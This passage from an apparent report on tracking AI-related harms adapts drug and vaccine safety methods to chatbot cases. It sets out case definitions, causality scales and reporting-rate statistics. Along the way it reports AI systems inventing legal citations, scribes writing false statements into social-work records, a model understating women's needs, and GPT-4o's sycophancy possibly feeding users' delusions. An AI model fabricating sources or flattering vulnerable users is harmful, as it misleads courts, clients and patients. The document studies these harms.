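Often the social worker and the client are the only people in the room, so she is the main safeguard against the scribe's errors. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's finding that social workers take full responsibility for the tools but differ widely in how reliable they think they are. A social worker who trusts the scribe will probably check less and so find fewer errors, which will seem to confirm her trust. A colleague who checks every line may correct several near misses a week. Unless somebody keeps the first draft or the recording, there is no record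 of her corrections, and both social workers' finished notes look equally free of errors.

Councils are best placed to collect these errors because they hold the contracts and the files. But according to Browne Jacobson, one of the study's main findings is that councils evaluate the tools for efficiency and pay less attention to their effect on people who receive care. A council that measures only time saved would count it as a success when a social worker approves drafts without reading them.

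Even a careful social worker would miss some kinds of error. The London School of Economics' *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) describes an experiment there in which researchers had Google's Gemma model generate and summarise case notes. The model played down women's physical and mental problems compared with men's. A social worker who reads one woman's summary may find nothing wrong with it, because the understatement is slight and only becomes visible when somebody compares many summaries of women with many of men. The result applies to Gemma, and a council's scribe may run on another model, but someone reading a single summary would have the same difficulty noticing this kind of error in any model.

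Social workers should also be well placed to see how clients themselves use chatbots, because they visit people at home. They might find that a teenager in foster care talks to a companion app until morning, or that a disabled man gave up a benefit claim because a chatbot told him he didn't qualify. There is very little evidence on this. A speaker at a webinar run by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care and protection, described research into how social workers and service users use AI, including a systematic review that was still under review. Nearly all the uses the speaker listed were by staff, such as transcribing meetings and retrieving information from case files.

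### Lawyers

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. They had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that it had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

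Courts are unusually good at catching this kind of error. The other side has a strong reason to look up every citation, the judge can also check, and there is a clear answer to whether a cited case exists. The filing also has a date and a name on it. When a judge describes the error in a public decision, anyone can count it without relying on a professional to report it.

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began tracking AI hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025 because he couldn't find much data on them. By 23 November 2026 his database had 2,334 cases, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, so he combines spontaneous reporting with active surveillance.

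Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material made up by generative AI. This is usually a fake citation, but other invented content also counts. An opponent's allegation is not enough, though Charlotin includes some decisions in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, which he calls "a judgment call on my part". Each entry gives the court, the date, who used the AI, the tool if known, what it made up, and any penalty. The list is free to download.

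The rule makes each entry fairly trustworthy, but it leaves out many errors. No court hears of a near miss, where a lawyer finds the fake case before filing. An opponent may point out the error privately, and the lawyer may withdraw the document. A busy judge may ignore a bad citation or deal with it at a hearing without writing anything down. Some courts publish few of their decisions. Charlotin says that his coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, counted 1,492 American cases among the 2,184 listed on 10 October, but this is not good evidence that American lawyers are especially careless.

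The list is public, so other people can test ideas with it. Riana Pfefferkorn downloaded the data in October 2025 for an analysis for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, and found that 90% of the law firms involved were solo practices or small firms. One reason may be limited access to legal research. The lawyers in *Mata* said that their limited research subscription made it hard to find federal cases. But most American law firms are small anyway, and a large firm may have more people to catch an error before it reaches the court. Most entries in Pfefferkorn's sample did not identify the AI tool. Half of those that did involved ChatGPT, but we can't say whether ChatGPT is worse than its competitors without knowing how many lawyers use each product.

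Judges use the database too. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, cited the database's count of 239 cases of AI hallucinations submitted by American lawyers, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026). Of 1,058 American cases at the start of June, about 60% involved people representing themselves and 40% involved lawyers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

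The latest figures seem to show a decline. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly attributes this to better AI models and tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may well be right about the models, but penalties may also have made lawyers more careful. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes courts taking a harder line.

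But part of the drop is probably due to a delay in cases reaching the database. Between 10 October and 23 November it grew by 150 cases, more than the 117 recorded for the quarter so far. If the quarters go by the date of the decision, as they seem to, at least 33 of those additions were decisions from earlier quarters. The most recent quarter will therefore look too low at first. Fake citations may also be giving way to errors that are harder to catch, such as a real case cited for something it never decided. Charlotin records these too, but someone has to read the cited case to notice the error.

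British counts of AI errors in court cases depend heavily on what they include. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list that reached 100 entries in October 2026. It includes suspected and disputed errors as well as confirmed ones, and its entries are not always separate judgments, as he explains in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026). He provisionally attributes 64% of the entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, but warns that this doesn't show which group makes errors more often. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments for undisclosed AI use and other problems with AI tools, and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

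The Bureau's broader search found problems that a list of fake citations might miss. In one assault case, a police officer had uploaded an interview transcript to Microsoft's Copilot and asked it to write a victim personal statement (VPS), which tells the court how a crime has affected someone. The officer wanted "the most tear-jerking VPS to make a judge or reader weep". The Court of Appeal upheld the four-year sentence but said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way.

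Lawyers also meet clients who have acted on a chatbot's legal advice. The self-represented litigants in Charlotin's database are the visible part of this group. One of the earliest, in Maine in June 2023, cited invented cases, and the court dismissed the complaint and ordered the litigant to pay costs. It is harder to know whether the AI changed the result. In Western Australia a month earlier, a man who probably had some help from AI cited authorities that didn't exist, but the court also found no merit in the rest of his appeal.

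People who never go to court are missing from such lists. A woman who accepts a bad divorce settlement because a chatbot called it generous may never discover the mistake, and if she does, she may tell only her new solicitor. Other clients damage their own cases before they hire a lawyer. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged, so they lack the protection that normally keeps a client's conversations with a lawyer out of evidence. A man who described his situation frankly to a chatbot may therefore have given the other side its strongest evidence against him.

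The same openness makes litigation a useful source for outsiders. A party to a lawsuit can often demand documents that a doctor or teacher could only ask for, including chat logs and a company's internal messages. Press reports on psychiatric harm have already drawn on private conversations that came out in lawsuits against AI companies. In the assault case, the exact prompt became public, which would be very unusual after a mistake in a hospital or council office. But cases take months or years, and a settlement may keep the documents private.

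Doctors and therapists belong in the comparison as well. The timings in the table are rough estimates, since few of the studies measured them.

| Profession | What they see | What they miss | How soon after the harm | Does a written record already exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and therapists | Delusions, suicidal thoughts, dependency and refused treatment, along with the patient's medical history | Most chatbot use that patients don't mention; usually the chat log | Within days in an emergency; after weeks or months if the problem builds slowly | Yes, in medical notes, but often without the chatbot |
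| Teachers | Deepfakes that pupils report, tiredness, falling marks and disputes over cheating | Images that stay among pupils, private attachments and their own false accusations | The same day for some deepfakes; months or never for attachment | Partly, in discipline and safeguarding files, often under another name |
| Social workers | Errors in AI drafts and, potentially, chatbot use in the client's home | Errors they approve, omissions and bias spread across many files | The same day if they check the draft; otherwise perhaps at the next review or complaint | Yes, but the case file may contain the error with nothing to mark it as one |
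| Lawyers | Invented citations, clients' mistakes and evidence disclosed in lawsuits | Bad advice that never leads to a dispute, and errors that people fix privately | Weeks or months after a filing; often years in a lawsuit over injury | Yes, and often public, once a judge has written about it |

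## What should count as a case?

In 2003 Colorado reported 2,947 cases of West Nile illness and Nebraska reported 1,942, while neighbouring Kansas reported 91. There was no geographical reason for the epidemic to spare Kansas. According to a chapter on vaccine safety in *Advances in Patient Safety* (2005), the likelier explanation is that Colorado and Nebraska included feverish illness in their criteria for a case and Kansas did not.

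The three states could at least compare their criteria, because each had a *case definition*, a set of written criteria for deciding whether an observation counts as a case and how certain it is. Most reports of harm from AI lack one. At Vanderbilt, Bergson and colleagues separated the 28 patients whose psychosis seemed to have worsened with chatbot use from the 28 who only had delusions about AI. A hospital that counted both groups as "AI psychosis" would report twice as many cases from the same notes, so nobody could sensibly add its total to Vanderbilt's.

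### Broad and narrow definitions

Definitions of AI-associated psychosis already differ a lot. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Joshua Au Yeung of King's College London and his colleagues defined it to include the onset or worsening of any "adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense or prolonged use of generative AI. Nielsen and Osler object in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) that this would cover a person with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps worse. Such a person often knows that something is wrong and hasn't lost touch with reality.

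A year later, in *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) limited the term to psychotic symptoms. That should give cleaner counts, but they recognise that a focus on psychosis could hide other harms. A chatbot might endorse an anorexic patient's ideas about her weight, for example, or give endless reassurance to someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

Epidemiologists describe this trade-off with two terms. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a definition includes, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it excludes. When a harm is rare, even a small loss of specificity can greatly inflate a count. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 patients have the harm. A definition with perfect sensitivity and 99% specificity would include all 100, but also 999 other people, so about ten in every eleven people counted would not have the harm.

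Someone looking for harms that nobody has thought of should probably accept those errors, because staff can sort doubtful reports later but can't recover reports they rejected. Finding out whether a harm became more common after a product update requires a narrow definition that stays the same for the counts before and after the update.

### Levels of certainty in vaccine safety

Vaccine researchers found a way to do both with the same set of reports. The Brighton Collaboration, formed in 2001, writes standard definitions of medical events that may follow vaccination. Its working groups had found nine different temperature cut-offs for fever in 120 vaccine studies. The group is still adding definitions to its *Case Definitions* page, including one in July 2026 for sudden inflammation inside the eye.

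Brighton definitions sort cases into levels according to the evidence available. For example, a case of intussusception, in which one piece of a child's bowel slides into the next, reaches level 1 if radiology, surgery or an autopsy confirms it. A clinic without a scanner can still report it at level 2 or 3 from clinical signs. Researchers can then count level 1 cases alone or all three levels together, depending on their question.

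Most of the harms that professionals attribute to AI can't be confirmed with a scan, so Brighton's definition of a behavioural condition is a closer model. *Neurodevelopmental delay* (Villagomez, Muñoz et al., 2019) defines a delay as performance in movement, language or problem-solving at least two standard deviations below the norm for the child's age, roughly the lowest 2%. The level of certainty depends on the assessor's training and the quality of the test. If the only tool is a checklist of milestones, certainty is low however severe the delay. Certainty also drops one level if the assessor needs an interpreter to judge a child's language, because she can't assess the answers directly.

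A severe delay can therefore be a level 3 case while a milder one is a level 1 case. Severity still helps decide which reports to read first, and all five drug regulators in *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* use it this way.

The levels don't depend on the presumed cause either. Brighton avoided the usual grades of "definite", "probable" and "possible" because they are ambiguous. A "probable" seizure after vaccination might mean that the child probably had a seizure, or that the vaccine probably caused it. Villagomez and colleagues also set no time limit between the mother's vaccination and the child's delay, because a definition can only help to test a cause later if doctors identify the outcome independently of the exposure. *Applicability of selected Brighton Collaboration case definitions in low-resource settings* describes how doctors in Addis Ababa did this, assigning levels to 203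 cases of eleven conditions whether or not the patients had received a COVID-19 vaccine.

Brighton also keeps reports with too little information for any of the three levels. In *Rare cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination*, two physicians in Germany reviewed reports of this nerve disorder and asked the senders for missing details. They put reports that were still incomplete in level 4 and those of patients who turned out not to have the syndrome in level 5.

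### Proposals for AI

In August 2026, Au Yeung and colleagues were still calling for a consensus definition of AI-associated psychosis. Other researchers have proposed ways to sort the cases.

John Torous directs the Division of Digital Psychiatry at a Harvard-affiliated hospital in Boston. After reading about AI psychosis in the news, he expected a wave of patients, but it never came. In 2026 he published *Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis* in *The Lancet Digital Health* with the computer scientist Matthew Flathers and the patient adviser Spencer Roux. The paper sorts cases by the chatbot's role. The chatbot is a *catalyst* if it sets off symptoms in a previously healthy person and an *amplifier* if it worsens existing symptoms. It is a *co-author* if it helps develop a harmful story, and an *object* if the delusion is about the chatbot itself.

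Torous gives examples in Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* If someone who is developing schizophrenia comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers, the chatbot is the object, and taking it away probably won't stop the illness. If a fake romance with a chatbot keeps a person with a well-managed illness awake all night, the chatbot is an amplifier, and taking it away might help a great deal.

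The roles are useful for planning treatment but hard to assign from a first report. "Catalyst" and "amplifier" are already conclusions about cause, and Torous himself says the catalyst role is very hard to prove. The roles also overlap, since a chatbot that a patient believes to be conscious may also keep him awake and add to his theories.

Bergson and colleagues used these roles to sort their 28 patients. They classed the chatbot as a catalyst in three cases, an amplifier in 18 and an object in six, and one case fitted no role. They never classed it as a co-author, perhaps because a doctor's note rarely reproduces the conversation in which a story developed. The raters agreed 83.3% of the time, but even two people who assigned roles at random in those proportions would agree about 47% of the time.

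*Digital Adverse Events* proposes a much wider category that covers unintended negative outcomes "temporally associated" with the use of digital systems, especially conversational AI. It describes each event on five axes: the kind of experience, the presumed mechanism, the severity, the user's vulnerability and the features of the system. If a widower stops seeing his friends after months with a companion app, a clinician might record social withdrawal as the experience, emotional dependence as the mechanism, moderate severity, recent bereavement as the vulnerability, and the app's romantic persona as the system feature. The Boston typology doesn't cover this case because the man isn't psychotic.

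This broad definition sets no minimum harm and no time limit, so even a bad mood after an evening with a chatbot could qualify. The five axes also don't cover the quality of the evidence, so a rumour about the widower and a psychiatrist's assessment of him could have identical entries.

Nielsen and Osler doubt that "AI psychosis" is a category. They argue that the term groups conditions that psychiatrists normally keep apart, merely because all of them involve AI. A belief that the neighbours are spying can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease, and nobody diagnoses "neighbour psychosis". They also point out that the main diagnostic manuals usually leave psychosis undefined, and that the standard description of a delusion, as a fixed belief that doesn't change with contrary evidence, doesn't clearly distinguish delusions from superstition or religious belief.

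This is a good reason not to create a new diagnosis, but raters can still agree reasonably well on simpler features. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) coded 185 accounts of harm from users and people close to them. Agreement between raters ranged from 0.44 to 0.80 across features, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Villagomez and colleagues call values above 0.4 adequate and prefer values above 0.6. So some features are already clear enough to count, and others need better wording.

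### Does the name assume a cause?

The term "AI psychosis" implies that AI causes the psychosis, as alcohol causes alcohol poisoning, and critics object that nobody has shown this. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, accept that patients may be vulnerable before they start using AI heavily. A doctor who accepts the label too early may stop looking for drugs, mania or the beginning of schizophrenia. Au Yeung and colleagues add that patients may interpret their experiences through a label they first met online or in a chatbot conversation.

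Olisaeloka and colleagues still keep the term as a provisional label because doctors, researchers and the public already use it. Au Yeung and colleagues prefer "AI-associated psychosis" and argue that a name helps clinicians recognise a pattern and ask about it. They compare it to internet gaming disorder, which the American diagnostic manual listed as a condition for further study before the International Classification of Diseases included gaming disorder in 2018.

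The word "associated" helps, but the definition still requires a chatbot. A doctor will use the term only if she already suspects a chatbot, so these cases can't show whether psychosis is more common among people who use chatbots. Brighton's approach would avoid this problem by using one definition for new delusions in anybody and a separate part of the report to record any chatbot use, or that there was none. The label could then remain as a search term, and its wording would matter much less.

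### What a report needs to contain

European guidance treats a drug report as valid if it has an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. The patient need not be named, since details such as initials, age or sex can identify them, according to *Evaluation of a simplified pharmacovigilance tool for general practitioners*.

Reports can meet this standard and still be of little use for judging what caused the harm. *Adverse event reporting practices in drug-resistant tuberculosis facilities across South Africa* examined 78 reports, 65 of which had all four elements. But about nine in ten of the 78 left out the patient's other medical conditions, and over half left out HIV status.

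A report about AI needs the same four elements and several more, with the AI product in place of the drug. The entries below describe an imaginary client.

| Item | Example of a useful entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Psychiatric nurse who sees the client weekly | Shows what the reporter could observe |
| Person affected | Woman, 34, who was also the user | The user and the person harmed may be different people |
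| Event | Stopped lithium on 3 May, manic by 20 May | Separates what happened from theories about it |
| Product and model version | ChatGPT phone app, paid plan, version unknown | A model can change while the product's name stays the same |
| Dates of use | Since January, daily from March | Shows whether heavy use began before the symptoms |
| Length and pattern of use | About four hours a night, mostly by voice | Reveals lost sleep and very long conversations |
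| Memory and persona settings | Memory on; she had asked it to act as a spiritual guide | Someone testing the default settings may get different replies |
| Chat log | Nurse read the last two weeks with the client's consent | Separates what the chatbot wrote from what the client recalls |
| Other explanations | Cannabis at weekends, recent divorce | Lets an investigator weigh other causes |

"Memory" here means details a chatbot keeps from earlier conversations, and a "persona" is a character the company or the user has given it. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest similar questions for what they call a technological history. They would also ask how attached the person is to the system, whether its answers have influenced important decisions, and what happens when the person stops using it. Olisaeloka and colleagues would ask whether use clusters around periods of sleeplessness, intoxication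 or acute stress.

The log should have a separate entry because psychiatrists can use it to settle questions they usually have to leave open. When a patient hears voices, the doctor has only the patient's description of them. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that a chatbot's output is real text or speech that other people can check, even if the patient has given it a delusional meaning.

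Only the first four elements should be compulsory, and "unknown" should be an acceptable answer to the rest. A reporter who doesn't know the model version can still give the product and a date, and the company may be able to work out the version from those. Even in the survey of 185 accounts, the researchers had the length of chatbot use for only 64. Requiring that detail would have excluded almost two-thirds of the accounts.

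*Identifying, Monitoring, and Reporting Adverse Events in Digital Mental Health* (Gomez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) already offers a minimum standard for trials in the UK. But researchers running a trial know who is using which product, whereas a GP whose patient mentions "an AI app" doesn't know which one the patient means.

### An illustrative definition

The following definition is only an illustration, and no organisation has adopted or tested it. It applies Brighton's idea of levels to both the event and the use of AI. A clinic normally records which vaccine it gave, but nobody keeps a comparable record of a person's chatbot use.

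A case is a harmful change in a person's condition or circumstances, or a false statement in a document that others rely on, that occurs when or after anyone uses an AI system.

| Level | Evidence for the event | Evidence for the use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A qualified professional examined the person, or compared the document with its source | A professional read the relevant log or original output and knows the product and dates |
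| 2 | A first-hand account or a professional's record, without that examination or comparison | The user's own account or partial screenshots, with the product named |
| 3 | A second-hand account | A second-hand account or an inference, perhaps with the product unknown |

The overall level is the weaker of the two, but the report includes both. Severity and presumed cause don't affect either. Reports with too little information for level 3 stay in the collection as unclassified.

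A man of 40 tells a psychiatrist that he has discovered an equation that will end all wars. She examines him, confirms with his GP that he has never had such ideas before, and, with his permission, reads the log of his conversations with a chatbot. This is a level 1 case. It would still be level 1 if he had been taking amphetamines, or if the log showed the chatbot urging him to see a doctor, because those facts bear on the cause of the delusion, which doesn't affect the level. For the same reason, the first episode in the UCSF case report would be level 1 despite the patient's stimulant use and lack of sleep.

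**A relapse known only from the family.** A woman tells a social worker that her brother, who has schizophrenia, has become paranoid again after weeks of typing to "some AI girlfriend" at night. He won't speak to anyone. The evidence for both parts of this report is level 3, even if the brother is in serious danger. If a psychiatrist later examines him and confirms the relapse, the evidence for it rises to level 1, but the case as a whole stays at level 3 until someone learns more about the app.

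That may seem harsh on the sister, who could be the best witness to how he was before, but excluding such reports would be much worse. Relatives, partners, friends and others close to the user supplied 90 of the 185 accounts in the survey. The researchers noted a loss of insight in 40.5% of all accounts, and people who don't realise they are ill are unlikely to report it themselves.

**A false statement in a social work record.** A council's AI scribe produces a note saying that a mother has had suicidal thoughts. The mother never said this, and the social worker notices the error only after approving the note. If the council has kept the recording and the first draft, the social worker can compare them, and the case is level 1. If the council deleted both on approval, the only evidence is what she and the mother remember. The contract shows which scribe the council used, but nothing proves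 that the scribe wrote the sentence rather than the social worker adding it by mistake. The case is therefore level 2, whether the mother lost her children or the council corrected the note the next morning. Councils could improve such reports by keeping drafts a few weeks longer.

### Why schools and courts need their own definitions

A psychiatric definition would have missed the social work case, because the mother had no symptoms and had never used the scribe. The same problem arises in schools. When a boy makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate, she may never have used the software and he may have used it for two minutes, so "intense or prolonged interaction" describes neither of them. *Digital Adverse Events* would not clearly cover her either, because it is about *unintended* outcomes of interaction with a system, and the boy may well have meant to humiliate her. Similarly, when a teacher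 wrongly accuses a pupil after running an AI-writing detector, the teacher may be the only person who used any AI.

The evidence also differs. A psychiatrist can establish that the girl is distressed, but not whether the picture is fake. To establish that, a school would need the original file, an admission from the boy or a trace of the app he used.

In court, the event is usually easy to establish, and an invented citation will nearly always have level 1 evidence. The use of AI is harder to establish, because lawyers can also copy a bad reference from somewhere else, and a lawyer who suspects that an opponent used a chatbot can't demand the log as easily as a doctor can ask a patient. Charlotin's rule for his database, which relies on what a court found or implied, is already a workable and fairly narrow case definition.

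Slow harms to learning are the hardest to define as cases. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, includes studies of use that researchers call excessive or maladaptive and that has negative consequences. That description would probably not cover a pupil who uses a chatbot for half an hour a day, as the school permits, and gradually loses the ability to plan an essay. A school could borrow from the definition of neurodevelopmental delay and measure the pupil's performance against a norm. If teachers had marked essays that he wrote under supervision before and after he started using the chatbot, they could document a decline quite well. Most schools would have to start collecting those essays before the problem appeared.

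## How can a real pattern be told from coincidence?

A man who becomes psychotic after a month of nightly chatbot conversations might have become psychotic that month anyway. A careful examination and a complete chat log show what happened to him, but not whether he would have become ill without the chatbot. Drug safety specialists face the same problem, and *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Ohta, Ota and Ohta, 2026) explains that they work on it at two levels. They judge how likely it is that a drug contributed to one patient's illness, and they study whole populations to find out whether the drug makes the illness more common.

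### Judging one patient's case

A *causality assessment* is a structured judgement about whether a drug caused an event in one patient. Many specialists use six categories from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC), the Swedish centre that runs the WHO's global database of drug reports. *Adverse Reaction Reporting*, from New Zealand's medicines regulator Medsafe, defines the two highest categories in similar terms. A link is *certain* if the timing is plausible, no other illness or substance could explain the event, the patient recovered after stopping the drug, and, if doctors had good reason to restart the drug, the event came back. The event must also be a recognisable effect of the drug or a clearly identifiable clinical event. A *probable* link doesn't require a restart, but other causes must be unlikely.

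A link is *possible* if the timing fits but another illness or drug could also explain the event. It is *unlikely* if the timing fits badly and other explanations are plausible. Assessors call a report *conditional* if they need more information and expect to get it, and *unassessable* if they need more information but can't get it.

Even for drugs, assessors hardly ever rate a causal link "certain". Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, sampled 50 American reports containing 325 pairs of a drug and an event, and found no certain link among them. Only 0.4% of the American reports from 2024 recorded that a reaction came back when the patient restarted the drug. The three experts who judged the pairs missed their target for agreement in a first practice round, and met it only after discussing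 how to read the criteria. A rating from one busy clinician without such practice is probably less reliable.

The woman in the UCSF case report came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. Under these definitions, the link between ChatGPT and her psychosis can be rated no higher than "possible", because she was taking a stimulant and had hardly slept, and either could help to explain the psychosis.

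The Naranjo scale, which researchers at the University of Toronto published in 1981, makes the reasoning more explicit. An assessor answers ten questions and adds up the points, with zero for "don't know". According to LiverTox, a US government reference work on drugs and the liver, a drug reaction is rated definite at 9 points or more, probable at 5 to 8, possible at 1 to 4, and doubtful at 0 or less. Pierre and colleagues didn't score their patient, so the answers below are only an illustration. They treat ChatGPT as the drug and her first episode as the event.

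| Question | Points for yes / no | Answer for the chatbot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there conclusive earlier reports of this reaction? | +1 / 0 | No, the published cases are inconclusive | 0 |
| Did the event come after the exposure? | +2 / −1 | Yes, going by the log | +2 |
| Did it improve when the exposure stopped? | +1 / 0 | Unclear, because she also received antipsychotics and stopped the stimulant | 0 |
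| Did it return when the exposure resumed? | +2 / −1 | Unclear, because the stimulant resumed too | 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 / +2 | Yes, the stimulant and lack of sleep | −1 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 / +1 | Nobody tried | 0 |
| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 / 0 | No equivalent | 0 |
| Did it get worse or better with the dose? | +1 / 0 | Unclear | 0 |
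| Had the patient reacted to a similar exposure before? | +1 / 0 | She had never used a chatbot | 0 |
| Is there objective evidence of the event? | +1 / 0 | Yes, hospital staff observed it | +1 |

The total is 2, or "possible". But a sceptic could argue that her illness may have begun before she first used ChatGPT, because she was already looking for an AI version of her brother that she was "supposed to find". The timing question would then score 0, and the total would fall to 0, or "doubtful". Someone more suspicious of the chatbot could count her recovery and relapse as answers to the questions about stopping and resuming. That would raise the total from 2 to 5 and make the link "probable".

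Drug cases have the same weakness. *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia* gives its case a score of 4, which would have been 7 if the doctors had ruled out the patient's other drugs. In a Spanish study that LiverTox cites, two reviewers rated 225 suspected liver injuries on the scale and agreed on only 45% of them.

The scale also favours suspects already known to cause the harm. Under LiverTox's instructions, assessors score each suspect separately and treat the highest scorer as the cause. The woman's stimulant would score 3, one more than ChatGPT. The extra point comes from the first question, because doctors have known for decades that stimulants can cause psychosis. Under the same instructions, assessors should also consider whether two suspects acted together, which seems quite plausible here because a stimulant and an absorbing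 conversation can both keep a tired person awake.

### What a chatbot makes hard to answer

The timing question is harder to answer when an illness, unlike a rash, has no clear starting date. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift into delusions over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. The exposure is easier to date because the log records the time of the first message. The 13-year-old girl whose parents found her messages had started using the chatbot three months before she reached hospital, according to the log, but her parents dated her strange behaviour to the final week. An assessor would still have to ask what she was like in the months between.

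Early illness may also lead to the chatbot use. Someone who is becoming psychotic often sleeps badly, avoids other people and feels that he has discovered something important, and a chatbot will discuss it with him at any hour. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who began spending most evenings alone with an AI only after doctors had diagnosed him with a first episode of psychosis. The conversations can't have caused an illness he already had, though they may have made it harder to treat. If he had first seen a doctor two months later, the chatbot might have appeared to have caused his psychosis.

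It is also hard to learn much from what happens when a patient stops using a chatbot and later resumes. A patient who enters hospital usually loses the chatbot on the same day that she gets medication and a quiet place to sleep, so it is hard to tell which change helped her. Doctors can't ethically give the chatbot back to see whether she falls ill again. If she returns to it herself, it may have changed, as it had for the UCSF patient, whose second episode came after an automatic upgrade from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Exposure is also hard to measure, because an hour spent on recipes isn't comparable to an hour spent on messages from the dead.

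Clinicians can use a chat log to check who introduced each part of a delusion, and the Naranjo scale has no equivalent check. In the UCSF case, the patient and ChatGPT each introduced parts of her delusion, but that doesn't show that she would have stayed well without the chatbot.

The review *Characterizing the spiral* concludes that no reported case has established that AI caused a delusion. This isn't reassuring, because assessors rarely rate a drug as the "certain" cause of a reaction, and the conclusion may stay true even if chatbots do cause some psychosis. According to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*, identifying a signal typically takes more than one report, and the centre's staff judge a series of cases by the criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965. These include how strong the association is, whether different observers find it, and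 whether more exposure brings more harm. Measuring the strength of an association requires knowing how often the illness occurs without the exposure.

### How many users would fall ill anyway?

About 25 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) gives a pooled estimate of roughly 27, rounded here to 25. At that rate, 800 million people, roughly the number who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, would have 200,000 new cases a year even if AI had no effect.

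The number of users has grown since. OpenAI announced more than 1 billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and by 2 November it had 1.2 billion a week, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). At the same rate, about 300,000 of those 1.2 billion would develop a psychotic disorder within a year, or more than 800 a day. The growth in users between July and November would raise the expected number of coincidences by about a fifth, even if the product became no more dangerous.

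The true background figure could be well above or below this estimate. *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study*, which covered 17 areas in six countries, found large differences in incidence between places. ChatGPT's users are also not a random sample of people. The calculation also leaves out people who already have a psychotic illness and relapse.

Defining exposure more narrowly reduces the number of coincidental cases. Suppose that 1% of users, or 12 million people, talk to the chatbot for hours every night. About 3,000 of them would become psychotic each year even if the chatbot had no effect. That is still enough to produce many sincere, detailed but misleading stories in newspapers and psychiatric journals.

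The same arithmetic shows how a real harm could go unnoticed. If heavy use doubled the risk, it would cause another 3,000 cases a year. That would be a serious harm, but it would raise the total among all users by only 1%, which no hospital would notice. So neither the number of published cases nor the lack of an obvious wave of patients is enough to establish whether chatbots cause psychosis.

Growth in use can also make a particular model seem to be the cause of harm. Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis seemed to worsen with chatbot use, 24 entered the records after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues note that this coincides with the model's known sycophancy, but that their study design can't establish causation. ChatGPT grew from about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, so most of the cases would probably have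 come after the release even if GPT-4o had been no worse than the model before it.

### Comparing reports about different products

Often nobody outside a company knows how many people use its product or how they use it. Drug regulators handle similar gaps with *disproportionality analysis*, which needs only the reports. It compares products by the share of their reports that concern a particular harm.

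Suppose a reporting system has 200 reports about one chatbot, 30 of which mention delusions, and 1,000 reports about all other chatbots, 40 of which do. The shares are 15% and 4%, and the first divided by the second is the *proportional reporting ratio*, 3.75. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4 to 5.9, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, and someone should read those 30 reports carefully.

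The ratio does not measure how often a chatbot harms its users. If this chatbot has as many users as all the others together, its users have sent in fewer reports of delusions per person (30 reports against 40 from the same number of users), even though its ratio is 3.75. The ratio also depends on complaints unrelated to delusions. In each of the changes below, the chatbot is as dangerous as before.

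| What changes | Delusions in reports on this chatbot | Delusions in reports on the others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 of 200 | 40 of 1,000 | 3.75 |
| A news story prompts 20 more reports of delusions about this chatbot | 50 of 220 | 40 of 1,000 | 5.7 |
| A lawsuit prompts 100 reports of delusions about a competitor | 30 of 200 | 140 of 1,100 | 1.2 |
| The company fixes a fault behind 100 other complaints | 30 of 100 | 40 of 1,000 | 7.5 |

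The lawsuit is the most worrying of these because it makes a possible signal disappear. An analyst can check for such effects by repeating the calculation with only the reports from before the publicity, or without those from law firms.

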